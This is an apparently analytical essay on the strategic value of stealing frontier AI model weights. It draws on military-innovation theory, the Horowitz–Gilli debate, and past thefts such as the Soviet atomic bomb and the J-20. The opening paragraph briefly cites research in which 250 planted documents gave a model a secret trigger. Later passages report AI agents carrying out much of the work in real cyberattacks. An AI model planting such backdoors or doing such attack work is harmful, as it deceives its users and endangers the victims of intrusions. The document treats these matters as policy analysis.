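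Lohn thought that China's desire for American models had limits. In his account, American companies compete to build the most capable systems, while China tries to get its models widely used by offering free ones that are good enough for many jobs. China blocks American AI services at home, and at the time of his testimony it had bought none of the chips that Washington had recently allowed it to buy. It also fears hidden flaws in foreign models, and Lohn cited research in which 250 planted documents were enough to give a model a secret trigger. A cyber unit can limit that risk better than a command staff can, because it can run the model on isolated machines and check the output before using it.

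Theft could also start to supply some of the organizational knowledge that the other uses need. Lohn observed that stolen blueprints have helped China less than the knowledge of how to turn them into working systems would. That knowledge has mostly stayed in engineers' heads. Keeping an advanced chip-making machine running, for example, takes decades of experience, even with the designs. But companies and governments are now writing down how they work so that AI agents can use the information, and spies can copy what they write down. A military could learn a great deal about maintenance or software testing this way, but less about command, because the owner's command procedures depend on the owner's forces.

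### What attackers have gained so far

In April, Lohn called the boost to China's intrusion ability "more hypothetical than realized." A Chinese attacker had already used about twenty Anthropic models together against real victims, but with familiar tools and nothing sophisticated. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that, as late as September, officials had seen no rise in attacks to match the record rate at which software makers were fixing flaws.

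On November 24, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) reported attacks since September in which people used AI agents to do much of the work. According to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026), the agents worked faster than human attackers, searched more thoroughly, learned at once from failure and cost little to run in large numbers. However, they exploited only known weaknesses, and their tools gave them no abilities that a typical attacker lacked. Their activity was noisy and therefore easy to detect, at least for now. The NCSC thought that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of it.

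In Horowitz's terms, this is a sustaining use. The attackers did what they had done before, only faster and more cheaply, and did not need a new doctrine. The timing also suggests rapid adoption. Z.AI's GLM-5.2, which AISI rated the best open-weight model for cyber work at the time of its tests, came out in June, and the rise began in September. Three months would be very fast for military innovation, though Martin does not connect the rise with any particular model.

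None of this required stealing a model. The NCSC attributed the low cost to capable open-weight models and to people who illegally resell access to closed ones. Theft would add only the stolen model's advantage over the models attackers could already use, which was large in December. A week after its November post, the NCSC published another, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The posts are compatible because the first describes what attackers did in the autumn and the second describes what the best models can now do.

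### How long the gain lasts

In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. According to The Decoder, British and American government evaluators found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, became available for download in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it performs about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 from June. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held.

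These figures allow a rough estimate of how long a stolen model stays useful. Let m be the number of months before a free model catches up with the stolen one, and a the number of months the thief needs to put the stolen model to work. The thief's advantage then lasts

w = m − a

months, or not at all if a is larger than m. If m is 6 and a cyber unit needs one month, the advantage lasts five months. If a supply service needs 18 months to put its records in order, free models will have overtaken the stolen one a year before it is ready. The supply service's work isn't wasted, because it can use a newer model with the same records, but the theft has contributed nothing to the result.

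AISI's gap applies only to cyber tasks, so m may differ for planning or analysis. An unreleased model with a two-year lead would leave the supply service with a six-month advantage.

The theory predicts only a small, brief first-mover advantage when both demands are low, so the use that benefits a thief soonest is also the least likely to shift the balance of power for long. Cyber operations may be a partial exception, because the results of a short advantage can outlast it. A state that copied an enemy's war plans or weapon designs during those five months would still have them afterward.

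Defenders' slowness could also prolong the advantage. According to Martin's September article, Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker's problems are technical, so a model can work on them directly, whereas a defender has to get many people to act. Lohn makes the same point about software fixes. AI can help write them, but organizations install them slowly because some systems are hard to shut down and a faulty fix can crash a system. By this reasoning, organizational capital matters a great deal in cyber conflict, but more for the defender than for the thief.

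### From access to military effect

Breaking into a network does not by itself give a state a military advantage. Suppose a state wants to disable an air-defense radar while its aircraft fly past. Its planners have to learn which computers the radar depends on and whether the enemy has a backup. The cyber unit has to keep its access secret for weeks or months and then act within the few minutes when the aircraft are in range. If it acts early, the enemy repairs the system or moves a second radar into place. If bad weather delays the flight, someone has to tell the unit to wait. The air commander also has to believe that the radar is off before sending in pilots, and may have no way to check.

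If this counterargument is right, military cyber operations belong much lower in the table. A small expert unit can carry out the intrusion, but targeting, timing and coordination require intelligence officers, air planners and a commander with authority over all of them. Battle management has the same requirements on a larger scale. Espionage needs less coordination because a stolen document is useful whenever it arrives. Sabotage meant to frighten or disrupt a country in general also needs less coordination.

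Cyber work may also be more demanding than it looks. In May 2025, the NCSC expected that in the near term only highly capable states, with money, good training data and expertise, would get AI's full potential in advanced cyber operations. Anthropic, drawing on its records of misuse, predicts that scaffolding will set the most dangerous attackers apart. Scaffolding is the code and tools they build around a model so that it can work through a whole operation by itself. A thief who stole only the weights would have to build its own scaffolding. The results on Zero Energy weaken the NCSC's forecast, because models now do unaided much of what used to take experts. They weaken the point about scaffolding less, because the testers also had to give the models tools and a place to work.

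The counterargument seems right about attacks that support troops in battle but much less convincing about spying. States spend most of their time at peace, when their cyber units mainly spy, so a state that stole a model could benefit for years without solving the coordination problem. In a war, a state with a weak joint staff would probably get a lot of intelligence and some disruption of civilian life, but few of the well-timed effects that help an army advance.

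### What evidence would decide between them

AISI or a similar body could run its ranges with human defenders on duty and end each attempt when the defenders noticed it. If success rates stayed close to 100 percent, the claim that cyber units gain quickly would be much stronger. If success rates fell sharply, a thief would need experienced operators to supervise the model, which would demand more of the thief's organization.

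A military exercise could test whether access to enemy networks produces a military effect. Two staffs of similar quality would command identical forces, except that one would have a cyber unit with a frontier model. The exercise would measure how many aircraft got through or how long the enemy's supplies stopped, rather than how many networks the unit entered. Repeating it with weaker staffs would show whether the model contributed less when the planning was worse.

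If the limit depends on the use, militaries should adopt new models first in cyber units, later in supply and analysis, and last in battle management. Procurement and incident records could test this prediction. A PLA tender for AI in cyber training would fit that order, but a single purchase would be weak evidence. If one military adopted all seven uses at about the same time, a general cause such as a determined leader or a sudden supply of chips would explain its progress better than differences between the uses.

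The autumn's attacks are consistent with both sides of the argument. Break-ins increased, and the NCSC's findings describe none that were timed to help a military operation. But Britain was not fighting the states that attack its networks, so there was no battle for the break-ins to support. Better evidence would come from a war in which one side acquired a much stronger model partway through and investigators could later compare the times of its network intrusions with its troop movements.

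## Whether organizational capital can be measured before adoption

An analyst who must judge a theft soon after it happens cannot wait for a war to see what the thief did with the model. In the example of the three rivals, A had 4 points of organization and battle management required 7, so A gained nothing. That forecast is useful only if the analyst could have given A that score of 4 before seeing it fail.

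### The charge of circularity

*Book Review* objects that Horowitz's organizational variable is so loosely defined that it invites a circular argument, in which a state adopts because it has the capacity and its adoption is the evidence of that capacity. Horowitz compares the variable to a company's organizational capital, which analysts calculate by subtracting the value of the company's physical assets from its stock market value. The remainder includes everything the physical assets don't explain, from good management to luck. A military has no stock price, so an analyst using the same method would have to start from the military's results, which the theory is supposed to predict.

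In *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010), which applies the theory to terrorist groups, Horowitz writes that researchers need a measure of capacity from just before the innovation appears. An organization's age meets this condition because researchers can look up its founding date without knowing whether it adopted the innovation.

His explanations of cases that don't fit his model are less secure. The Tamil Tigers of Sri Lanka carried out 191 suicide attacks between 1981 and 2003, almost as many as all the groups in the Middle East combined, although his model gives non-religious groups like them a low chance of adopting the tactic. He points out that the group was young and suggests that it may also have had an especially broad view of its task, which he did not measure. That may be true, but if the Tigers had never adopted suicide attacks, he could just as easily have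 said their view was narrow.

### Do younger groups adopt more?

Suicide bombing is a good test of organizational limits because it requires little money. By one common estimate, a bomb costs about $150. The organizational demands are much greater. A group has to recruit people for certain death, replace training in how to escape capture and withstand interrogation, and accept the loss of members it has trained.

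Horowitz studied the 233 terrorist groups in a database covering 1968 to 2006 that had attacked more than once and killed at least one person. Of these, 41 had used suicide bombing. He measured each group's age as the years from its founding to 2006, so the Provisional IRA, founded in 1969, scored 37. After he controlled for motives, regions and links to al-Qaeda, a group ten years older had about 38 percent lower odds of having adopted suicide bombing.

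Most of this effect came from religious groups. In its first five years, a religious group had a 50 to 60 percent chance of adopting, but by year 22 that had fallen to 15 percent. For nonreligious groups the chance was below 10 percent at every age, and the effect of age was not statistically significant. Horowitz thinks religious networks carried the practical knowledge from group to group. Al-Qaeda had money, weapons and committed members, but Osama bin Laden still sent operatives to learn from Hezbollah before the 1998 embassy bombings. If he is right about these networks, youth helped mainly the groups that also had someone to teach them, and a state that steals a model would usually have no teacher.

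The political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli (2014), in *The spread of military innovations*, argued that the case of suicide bombing no longer supports the theory once researchers correct the study's design. They objected, among other things, that Horowitz counted age back from 2006 whether or not a group was still active. Two groups founded in 1983 and 2005 that each lasted a year would score 23 and 1, though neither had time to become bureaucratic. They also found that 18 of the 41 adopters had formed after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Those attacks and the wars that followed may have produced groups that wanted to use suicide bombing from the start, in which case their youth would not be evidence of flexibility.

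Horowitz replied in January 2015, and Gilli and Gilli quoted and answered his points in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz*. Horowitz defended using the founding date because the theory's core prediction compares groups founded before 1981, the year he gives for the tactic's first use, with those founded later. He also ran new tests that controlled for each group's last year of activity and dropped groups that had disappeared before 1987. The Gillis answered that Horowitz's argument turned a theory about flexibility into one about when a group was active. A group active from 1977 to 1987 saw very few suicide attacks, while one active in the following decade could learn from the Tamil Tigers and Hamas. They did not think the new tests could separate the two explanations.

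A table in Horowitz's original article gives better evidence on this point. It lists each adopter's age in the year it adopted, which avoids the problem of counting from 2006, and it shows that adopters tended to be young even in the early years. But the table covers only adopters, who could be mostly young simply because most active groups were.

The Gillis preferred to measure size because Horowitz had taken the terms "sustaining" and "disruptive" from the management scholar Clayton Christensen, who wrote about why large firms, rather than old ones, struggle with disruptive innovations. Horowitz replied that his theory drew on a wider literature and gave no reason to expect size to matter. The Gillis then quoted a footnote in which he had suggested that larger groups might adopt less often and had regretted the lack of data to test this. They had since gathered the data and found that size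 had either no effect or a positive one, whereas the theory would suggest a negative one. Horowitz objected that their size categories were too coarse, since one ran from 100 to 1,000 members. They conceded the point but noted that his own tests of size gave similar results.

Age and size are also hard to separate. *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations* (Clauset and Gleditsch, 2012) found that attacks help a group grow and that growth leads to more attacks, so experience and size tend to rise together.

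### Inability and lack of interest

The Gillis' third objection is more damaging to the theory. Horowitz assumed that every terrorist group had an interest in suicide bombing because all faced the threat of extinction. If some groups had no use for the tactic, his model wrongly counts them as unable to adopt it. The Gillis therefore added a measure of incentive, the number of armored vehicles per hundred soldiers in the army each group was fighting. They reasoned that groups turn to suicide attacks when ordinary attacks cannot reach a well-protected enemy.

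With this control, the theory's key variable was not statistically significant at the 5 percent level in 7 of 9 models, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least as strong 5 percent of the time or more. This case therefore doesn't clearly support the theory, but it also doesn't prove that organization had no effect, especially with only 41 adopters to study.

Horowitz doubted the new measure. He argued that suicide bombers mostly attack fixed targets such as bases and police stations, and that Hamas bombed Israeli buses in the 1990s, so the number of tanks has little to do with suicide bombing. The data on armor also stopped in 2001, before the decade when the tactic was most common. He added that terrorism is a weapon of the weak, so strong armies would be expected to face more of it in any case.

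The Gillis accepted that armor was an imperfect measure but thought that a state with many armored vehicles would use some of them to guard its bases. By their count, 64.5 percent of suicide attacks hit security targets, 12.2 percent political ones and 23.3 percent civilians. They left out later data because several states raised military spending in response to suicide attacks, which would confuse cause and effect. For the same reason, they used armor levels from 1981, before the tactic spread. Their result held when they controlled for national wealth. Weakness cannot be the whole explanation, because 192 of the 233 groups never adopted the tactic. Their answers are mostly convincing, though nobody in the exchange had data on how well states protected the targets themselves.

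*Industrialized Martyrdom* (Goldenberg 2023), a dissertation on 140 armed groups between 1998 and 2012, partly supports both sides. Older groups carried out fewer suicide attacks, as did groups that took up the tactic late in their history, while groups facing larger state forces carried out more. Goldenberg counted attacks rather than first adoption, so the results don't settle the original dispute. But Hezbollah and Hamas moved away from suicide bombing as they built up missiles and rockets, which suggests that an old organization may turn down an innovation because it has a better alternative.

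The same question arises for states. The reviewer in *Book Review* complains that Horowitz explains the supply of military power but neglects the demand for it. His theory does not explain why states spend anywhere from 1 to 10 percent of their national income on their militaries, and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons despite having one of the world's poorest economies. The reviewer says someone who puts demand first would argue that a state that really wants an innovation will get it. Horowitz answers that motives may explain which states try but not which succeed, and that scholars often infer a threat from the adoption it is meant to explain. He is right that explaining adoption by how badly a state wanted a weapon can be as circular as explaining it by the state's capacity.

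He has a weaker answer to a related point in the review. States can foresee their own limits, so a state that expects to fail at adoption may never try. To outsiders, it looks the same as a state that was not interested.

A theft shows that somebody wanted the model, but that may have been only the intelligence service that took it. Before blaming an army's organization for leaving a stolen model unused, an analyst would need to know whether the army had ever sought such a model, for instance in its budget requests or exercises.

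The Gillis argue in *The diffusion of drone warfare* (2016) that adopting a military innovation takes organizational and infrastructural support, and in their reply to Horowitz they say that organizational challenges constrain the spread of drones. But they dispute that the suicide-bombing data show an organizational constraint.

### What an analyst could measure

The figures militaries already collect are of limited use here. Army Times' *The US military measures readiness. What about adaptability?* (2026) notes that readiness reports count people, equipment and training, and can't predict how a unit will respond when its beliefs about the battlefield are wrong. An analyst would need other records, preferably ones a military made for its own purposes before the theft. The first three of the six measures below are close to Horowitz's own, and none of the six has been tested on a stolen model.

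**Breadth of mission.** Before an organization tries a new method, its doctrine and planning documents can show whether the method conflicts with how it defines its mission. The Provisional IRA's criteria for a successful operation included the safety of its volunteers, which is hard to reconcile with suicide bombing. A military whose manuals define success as the commander's personal control of every strike would have similar trouble with AI-run battle management. But an organization can easily write a broad mission statement without acting on it, and an analyst who already knows the outcome can usually find a passage to fit it.

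**Experimentation budgets.** A budget for trials shows that somebody has permission to experiment, but it may not show much about the rest of the force. According to an article in the defense magazine War on the Rocks, special organizations outside the Pentagon's regular structure lead most of its innovation efforts. A small budget can mislead too. US Army War College's *Constraint Breeds Lethality* argues that scarcity led Russia to make better choices about military AI than the West made with abundant resources. The number of trials a military cancels might be more informative than its spending. Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends discarding failures quickly, and a program in which every trial succeeds is probably not testing anything difficult.

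**Time since defeat or reform.** A recent defeat or reform would suggest a more flexible military. Defeats are easy to date, but it is hard to decide which wars count. If Vietnam was the last major American defeat, 51 years had passed by 2026, measured from the fall of Saigon. If Vietnam doesn't count, the last one could date back to the eighteenth century. Reforms are hard to date because a military can announce one years before its units behave differently.

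Age also cannot explain why the same military succeeds with one change and fails with another. The US Army adopted a doctrine called Active Defense in 1976 and replaced it only six years later with AirLand Battle, which lasted much longer. *The Innovation Gamble* (Magula, 2026) compares these two doctrines and six other peacetime innovations. It finds that changes lasted when the organization tested the idea before spreading it and controlled all the parts that had to change together: how the force fights, its equipment and its structure. Both conditions can in principle be observed before the outcome is known. However, Magula studied only eight cases and already knew how they had turned out.

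**Time from pilot to fielding** is the measure closest to what the analyst wants, which is an estimate of how many months a thief would need to put a model to work. If a supply service took 18 months to put its last three software tools into ordinary units, it will probably not field a stolen model in six. The estimate also has to account for failed pilots. If a military runs ten pilots, fields two after six months and never fields the other eight, an analyst who looks only at the fielded systems would wrongly conclude that it adopts quickly.

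Fielding a system also doesn't guarantee that operators will use it. They adopt AI they trust and refuse what they don't, according to another War on the Rocks article, and the Carnegie Endowment warns that deep cuts to the Pentagon's testing capacity could discourage adoption. A military that skips tests may therefore appear to adopt AI quickly while its new systems go unused.

For data-sharing rules, the important question is who can refuse when one service asks for another's records. Written rules are a weak guide to practice, since officers may ignore an order to share or pass files informally where no rule allows it. How long real requests take would be better evidence, but outsiders seldom see it. A related sign is whether one office is in charge of putting the new technology into use. Lopez's *Innovating in War* makes such a "lead agent" the center of a theory of wartime adoption.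 It is easy to confirm that the office exists, but much harder to confirm that it can overrule a service.

**Promotion of technical officers.** An analyst can compare the promotion rate of officers trained in AI with that of others who entered in the same year. A lower rate would suggest that ambitious officers should avoid the field, but the groups are often too small to support a firm conclusion. If 70 percent of eligible officers are promoted, the expected number among 20 technical officers is 14, and chance could easily explain a result of 12. Where they serve after promotion also matters, because the Carnegie Endowment wants technical talent among warfighters as well as in headquarters.

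### From scores to a forecast

An analyst still has to combine the measures, and the choice of weights can decide the result. Suppose a military scores 9 out of 10 on three of the six measures and 4 on the other three. With equal weights its average is 6.5, just short of the 7 points that battle management required in the earlier example. If the analyst counts the three high scores double, the average rises to 7.3, above the threshold. The threshold was also invented, and there is still no first user whose score could help set it. For now, the measures are better suited to ranking rivals than to predicting which of them would succeed.

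Analysts could use open-weight models to test the ranking without waiting for a theft. They could score thirty militaries today, publish the scores, and check in three years which ones routinely use such models in ordinary units. Every military can download the same files, so differences in access would matter little, although the analysts would still have to allow for differences in money, chips and interest. The scores would also have to predict adoption better than simply assuming that no group adopts, which would have been right for 82 percent of Horowitz's 233 groups.

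## What past thefts of military technology delivered

Earlier thefts of military technology also help us judge what a stolen AI model would be worth, because historians know what several of the thieves built. The Soviet Union, with help from spies, tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did. China took files on American stealth fighters but still had trouble matching the aircraft years later. In both cases, most of the work came after the theft, when the thief had to manufacture the weapon. A stolen model needs no manufacturing, so these cases are an imperfect guide to its value.

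### Why weapons became harder to copy

Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that, contrary to a common assumption in political science, a rising state can no longer catch up cheaply by copying the leader's weapons. They argue that this was possible around 1900 but stopped being possible as weapons grew more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of parts in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Any part can interfere with any other, so the number of possible faults grows faster than the number of parts. An aircraft with 300 parts has about 45,000 pairs of parts, while one with 300,000 has about 45 billion.

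The more complex a technology is, the more absorptive capacity a thief needs to copy it. Absorptive capacity is the laboratories, test facilities, skilled workers and past experience that let a country use foreign knowledge. During the First World War, Rolls-Royce, a car maker, could deliver a reliable aircraft engine within a year. By the late Cold War, moving into a new technology like this was much harder. The Soviet Union learned from the John Walker spy ring how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them.

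Complexity also makes more of the necessary knowledge tacit, meaning that people learn it from experience and can't fully write it down. The United States lost some of its own tacit knowledge about a nuclear warhead material, code-named Fogbank, that it had made in the 1980s. It had kept few records, and almost all the experts had retired or left by the time it needed more of it. Making the material again took ten years and more than $90 million. Tacit knowledge is also scattered among many people. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35 fighter, so a single defector could bring only a fraction of what they knew.

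### The battleship and the stealth fighter

The Gillis test their argument by comparing two rising powers. Germany set out to match Britain's battleships between 1890 and the First World War, and China tried to match the American F-22 stealth fighter between 1991 and 2018. If copying had become easier, China should have done better. Its economy grew by 3,092 percent over the period, compared with 88 percent for Germany's, and it had far more access to foreign technology.

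Britain commissioned HMS Dreadnought in 1906. Germany had little more than a decade of experience building warships, and its naval leadership had ignored intelligence about the new design and obstructed research on turbines. Germany still matched the ship within three to five years. German companies were making modern turbines by 1910–11, and Krupp's six-inch armor protected a ship about as well as eight-inch British armor. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, the two fleets' hit rates were almost the same, 2.45 percent for the British and 2.3 percent for the Germans.

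Chinese hackers broke into Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and accessed about fifty terabytes of data, including designs for stealth fighters. China also obtained an American F-117 stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia, and Russian experts taught Chinese workers to assemble the Su-27 fighter. China's own stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017, but the Gillis judge it inferior to the F-22. Parts of its sides and rear show up on radar, as do the small wings near its nose. China spent about $22 billion on engines for combat aircraft between 2010 and 2015, but an engine meant for the J-20 exploded in a ground test. At an air show in November 2018, three of the four J-20s that performed had Russian engines.

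Andrea and Mauro Gilli find that imitation saved China little. China's J-20 fighter took about twenty years from program launch to service, as long as the American F-22. They estimate that each J-20 costs 14 to 20 percent less than an F-22, but the prices they cite, $100–120 million for the J-20 and $143 million for the F-22, imply 16 to 30 percent. They add that even the United States could not easily reproduce the F-22. A 2017 study for the US Air Force found that restarting production, which had stopped six years earlier, would cost $10 billion.

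The J-20 is good evidence that stolen designs do not quickly yield an equal aircraft. It is weaker evidence of how much time the theft saved, because nobody knows how long the J-20 would have taken without it. China began the project in the late 1990s, so hacking in 2007 could not have shortened the first decade. The German and Chinese cases also differ in existing industrial strength, not just in the complexity of the technology. Krupp and the German chemical industry were among the best in the world at armor and propellants, so Germany had more to build on than its short record in warships suggests.

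### Objections, and Chinese aircraft since 2019

The Gillis attacked the views of Horowitz, among others, quoting him as saying that specific technologies are not difficult to copy and that military technology could become "lootable" as more of it comes from commercial firms. The debate continued in *Correspondence* (2019), an exchange between Horowitz, Shahryar Pasandideh and the Gillis in the same journal. The disagreement bears directly on theft because Horowitz's theory holds that much of the difficulty lies in changing an organization to use a technology, while the Gillis argue that it comes earlier, in making the technology at all.

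The political scientist Robert Farley raised other objections in The Diplomat (*From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth*, 2019). He pointed out that governments restrict exports because technical difficulty alone does not keep technology from spreading. He also thought the Gillis had neglected the arms trade, through which states legally acquire weapons and the technology behind them. If buyers get training and technical help along with the hardware, as China did from Russia, they can gain tacit knowledge that a hacker would miss.

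Farley also noted that China was ahead of every country except the United States in stealth. The Gillis replied in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* that second place in stealth may be worth little, because a few loose fasteners can make a fighter visible to sensors. Their argument is convincing for a fight against an F-22 but less so for a war against a country with older aircraft and radars.

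Mauro Gilli told the journalist Franz-Stefan Gady in an interview that the most common objection was that a state with enough political will can find a way. He replied that China had been working on this type of engine since the 1980s and that political will would not shorten the learning. The best evidence for the objection is the bomber that the Soviet Union copied in the 1940s, but it was a much simpler machine.

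Cheung, Lucyshyn and Rigilano (2019) view imitation more favorably in *The Role of Technology Transfers in China's Defense Technological and Industrial Development*. They argue that foreign technology, and China's growing ability to absorb it, did more than anything else to revive the country's defense industry. They count purchases and joint projects as well as espionage, and they compare China mainly with its own past, whereas the Gillis use the F-22 as their benchmark. Both views can be right, since an industry can improve enormously and still be behind the leader.

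The Gillis' evidence ends in early 2019. China flew a J-20 with Chinese engines at the Zhuhai air show in 2021 and displayed a second stealth fighter, the J-35A, there in 2024. The engine trouble therefore seems to have been a long delay rather than a permanent barrier, which fits the Gillis' statement that China was not destined to fail. Whether China has caught up is still unclear, because observers at an air show cannot tell how an aircraft looks on radar or how often its engines need an overhaul.

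### What spies gave the Soviet bomb

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, gave the Soviet Union a sketch of the American plutonium bomb with its main dimensions. He also explained implosion, which sets the bomb off by squeezing its core with ordinary explosives. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* describes the first Soviet bomb, tested on August 29, 1949, as a near copy of the American one.

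Spies also told Soviet scientists which approaches not to try. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a report for the US Congress, explains that the United States built three plants to produce bomb-grade uranium, each with a different method, because it did not know which process would work best. The process Fuchs had worked on proved far superior.

Estimates of the time that espionage saved the Soviet bomb program range from roughly one to three years. The chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission said in November 1950 that Fuchs had saved the Soviets between one and two years, according to the news report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. The Joint Committee put the combined effect of four suspected or proven spies at 18 months or more. The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates of about two years. The historian David Holloway, who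 had access to Soviet archives and participants, reports that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage, according to a summary of his book in Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995). That implies a saving of two to three years.

The Soviet Union still had to do most of the work of building a bomb. The CIA estimated in 1950 that as many as 460,000 people were working on the project, many of them producing uranium and plutonium, which spies could not supply in quantity. Holloway also stresses that Soviet physicists could use the stolen information because their own research was already advanced. A country without such physicists would have gained much less from it.

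Stalin and his security chief, Lavrentii Beria, knew a good deal about the American atomic project before the summer of 1945 but did not hurry their own. Beria suspected that the reports were a trick to make the Soviet Union waste money. After Hiroshima, Stalin told the Soviet project's scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, to ask for whatever he liked. This fits Horowitz's idea of a demonstration point, and it shows that a state can hold a secret for years without recognizing its value. Secrecy also slowed the scientists. Kurchatov could not tell colleagues where his ideas came from, so he suggested promising lines of research at seminars and let them repeat the work.

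Holloway writes in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* that Fuchs also passed on early American ideas for a hydrogen bomb. These did not help at all, because they were wrong. The Americans found this out in 1950, but Soviet scientists kept trying to build a weapon from them until early 1954. The first Soviet hydrogen bomb, tested in 1953, used a different design that Soviet scientists had developed themselves. A thief who steals plans for something that has never worked may copy the owner's mistakes and not learn when the owner corrects them.

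### A bomber copied piece by piece

In 1944 several American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East. The Soviet government sent the crews home and kept the aircraft. In June 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the bomber within two years. Developing the B-29 had cost the United States about $3 billion, more than the Manhattan Project, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009).

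Tupolev's engineers took one aircraft apart, kept another as a reference and flew a third. They measured and photographed about 105,000 parts and made 40,000 drawings, and 900 factories and institutes worked on the project (CBS News' *Piece By Piece*). Soviet mills could not roll aluminum to American thicknesses, so engineers had to decide for each piece whether a slightly thicker or thinner metric sheet would do. They kept the total weight within one percent of the target. The computers that aimed the guns by remote control needed parts that Soviet industry had never made.

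The Tu-4, the Soviet copy of the B-29, first flew in May 1947, and the Soviet Union eventually built about 850. The early ones had engine fires, just as the B-29 did. Stalin had forbidden most changes because a change to one part could force changes to others. Tupolev feared that Beria would treat any deviation as treason.

The Tu-4 is the strongest case for theft among these weapons, because it gave the Soviet Union a modern bomber in two years and a more capable aircraft industry. According to the magazine, the project modernized the whole industry, down to its smallest suppliers. But some of the conditions were unusual. The Soviet Union had complete, working aircraft to take apart, its engine makers had built American designs under license for years, and the state could put hundreds of factories on one project under threat of prison.

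### What 189,725 stolen reports were worth

Famous thefts are a biased sample, since historians write more about thefts that produced a weapon than about stolen files nobody used. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) avoids much of this bias. It uses the records of the Stasi, the East German security service, to estimate how two decades of economic spying affected the country's industry.

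The data come from a Stasi database that survived the fall of the Berlin Wall largely by luck. It lists 189,725 scientific and technical items that informants delivered between 1968 and 1989, each with a date, a source and keywords, according to an earlier version of the study, Glitz and Meyersson (2017). The economists matched the 2,000 most common keywords to 16 industries. About two-thirds of the items they could assign to an industry concerned computers and electronics.

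For each industry they calculated the gap in total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labor and capital:

gap = ln(West German productivity) − ln(East German productivity)

They then tested whether the gap shrank more, or grew less, in industries that had recently received more stolen information. They controlled for the initial size of the gap and for each side's research, measured by patent applications.

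The Stasi might have sent its spies to industries that were about to improve anyway, which would make espionage look more useful than it was. Glitz and Meyersson therefore repeated the test using only informants who were already active at the beginning, and again using the sudden loss of informants. Both tests gave somewhat larger effects. They also found no effect on the gap between West Germany and other developed economies, which Stasi reports should not have affected.

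According to the published study, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War without espionage. An industry at 40 percent of the West German level, for example, would have been at about 35 percent. The headline figure in the 2017 version was smaller. There, the average gap was 189 percent and would have been 6.3 percentage points wider without espionage. The size of the effect is therefore less certain than its direction. Electronics received the most stolen information but was still very far behind. In the 2017 version, its gap was 416 percent and would have been an estimated 562 percent without espionage.

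A few high-quality items produced most of the gains. Industries that were already close to the West German level gained the most, as one would expect if absorptive capacity matters. The study covers civilian industry, so it can't show how much stolen technology helps an army. For Soviet weapons, the CIA estimated in a 1985 assessment cited by Cheung and colleagues that stolen Western technology could cut up to two years from research projects at an advanced stage and up to five years from those at an earlier stage.

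### Which obstacles disappear with a model

All these thieves had to build hardware from the information they stole, whereas stolen model weights are a finished product. The comparison below is an inference from the historical cases.

| Obstacle | Stolen weapon design | Stolen model |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Factories, tools and trained workers | None for the model; chips are still necessary |
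| Materials and tolerances | Tiny errors can ruin performance | None; a copied file is identical |
| The builders' tacit knowledge | Necessary to make the weapon work | Unnecessary for running the model, necessary for building the next one |
| Integration | Parts have to work together in one machine | The model has to work with the thief's data, networks and weapons |
| Testing | Prototypes, test ranges and test pilots | Trials on the thief's own tasks |
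| Upkeep | Spare parts and overhauls | Chip repairs, software fixes and new data |
| Improvement | A design team of the thief's own | Researchers and compute of the thief's own |

The largest difference is that using a stolen model takes less tacit knowledge. An engineer who copies a jet engine has to know how to cast each blade, but one who runs a stolen model doesn't need to know why the weights have the values they do or which training experiments failed, because the weights already contain the results of that work. The thief does need the program that uses the weights to compute the model's outputs. If the thief didn't steal that too, competent AI engineers could probably reconstruct it.

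A thief with enough chips could also load a stolen AI model the same day and test whether it works, whereas Soviet scientists spent years on Fuchs's hydrogen bomb ideas. Research notes stolen with the model would carry the same risk as Fuchs's ideas, because they might describe an approach that the developer later abandoned.

The Gillis' argument about manufacturing still applies to the chips needed to run a stolen model. Making advanced chips takes extreme precision and long experience, which stolen designs don't provide. This doesn't matter to a thief that already has enough chips, but a thief that has to make them faces a problem similar to the one China had with engines.

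Integration remains the largest obstacle to using the stolen model itself. In 2019 the Gillis expected that countries would need heavy investment and much trial and error to put AI into their weapons. Their best examples are of software written for one machine, such as a particular fighter's flight controls, which would be of little use in another aircraft. A general model is more portable, though missing data and uncooperative military services would still limit its use.

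A failed trial of a model wastes a few minutes of computing time, whereas a failed test of a fighter's engine can destroy the engine. But it is harder to establish that a model works. A test can show whether an engine delivers its thrust, while a model that gives good advice in a thousand exercises may still give bad advice in a war unlike any of them.

Upkeep was a serious problem for some of China's copied aircraft. At one point, the Chinese engines in China's version of the Su-27 reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 flight hours, compared with every 400 hours in the Russian original. An AI model does not wear out, but its users still have to repair the software around it and adapt as enemies change their methods.

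### Is a model more like the bomb or the fighter?

An atomic bomb is useful even if the enemy has a better one. The first Soviet bomb copied a four-year-old design and still ended the American monopoly. A stealth fighter's value depends much more on the enemy it faces, and small defects can remove most of that value.

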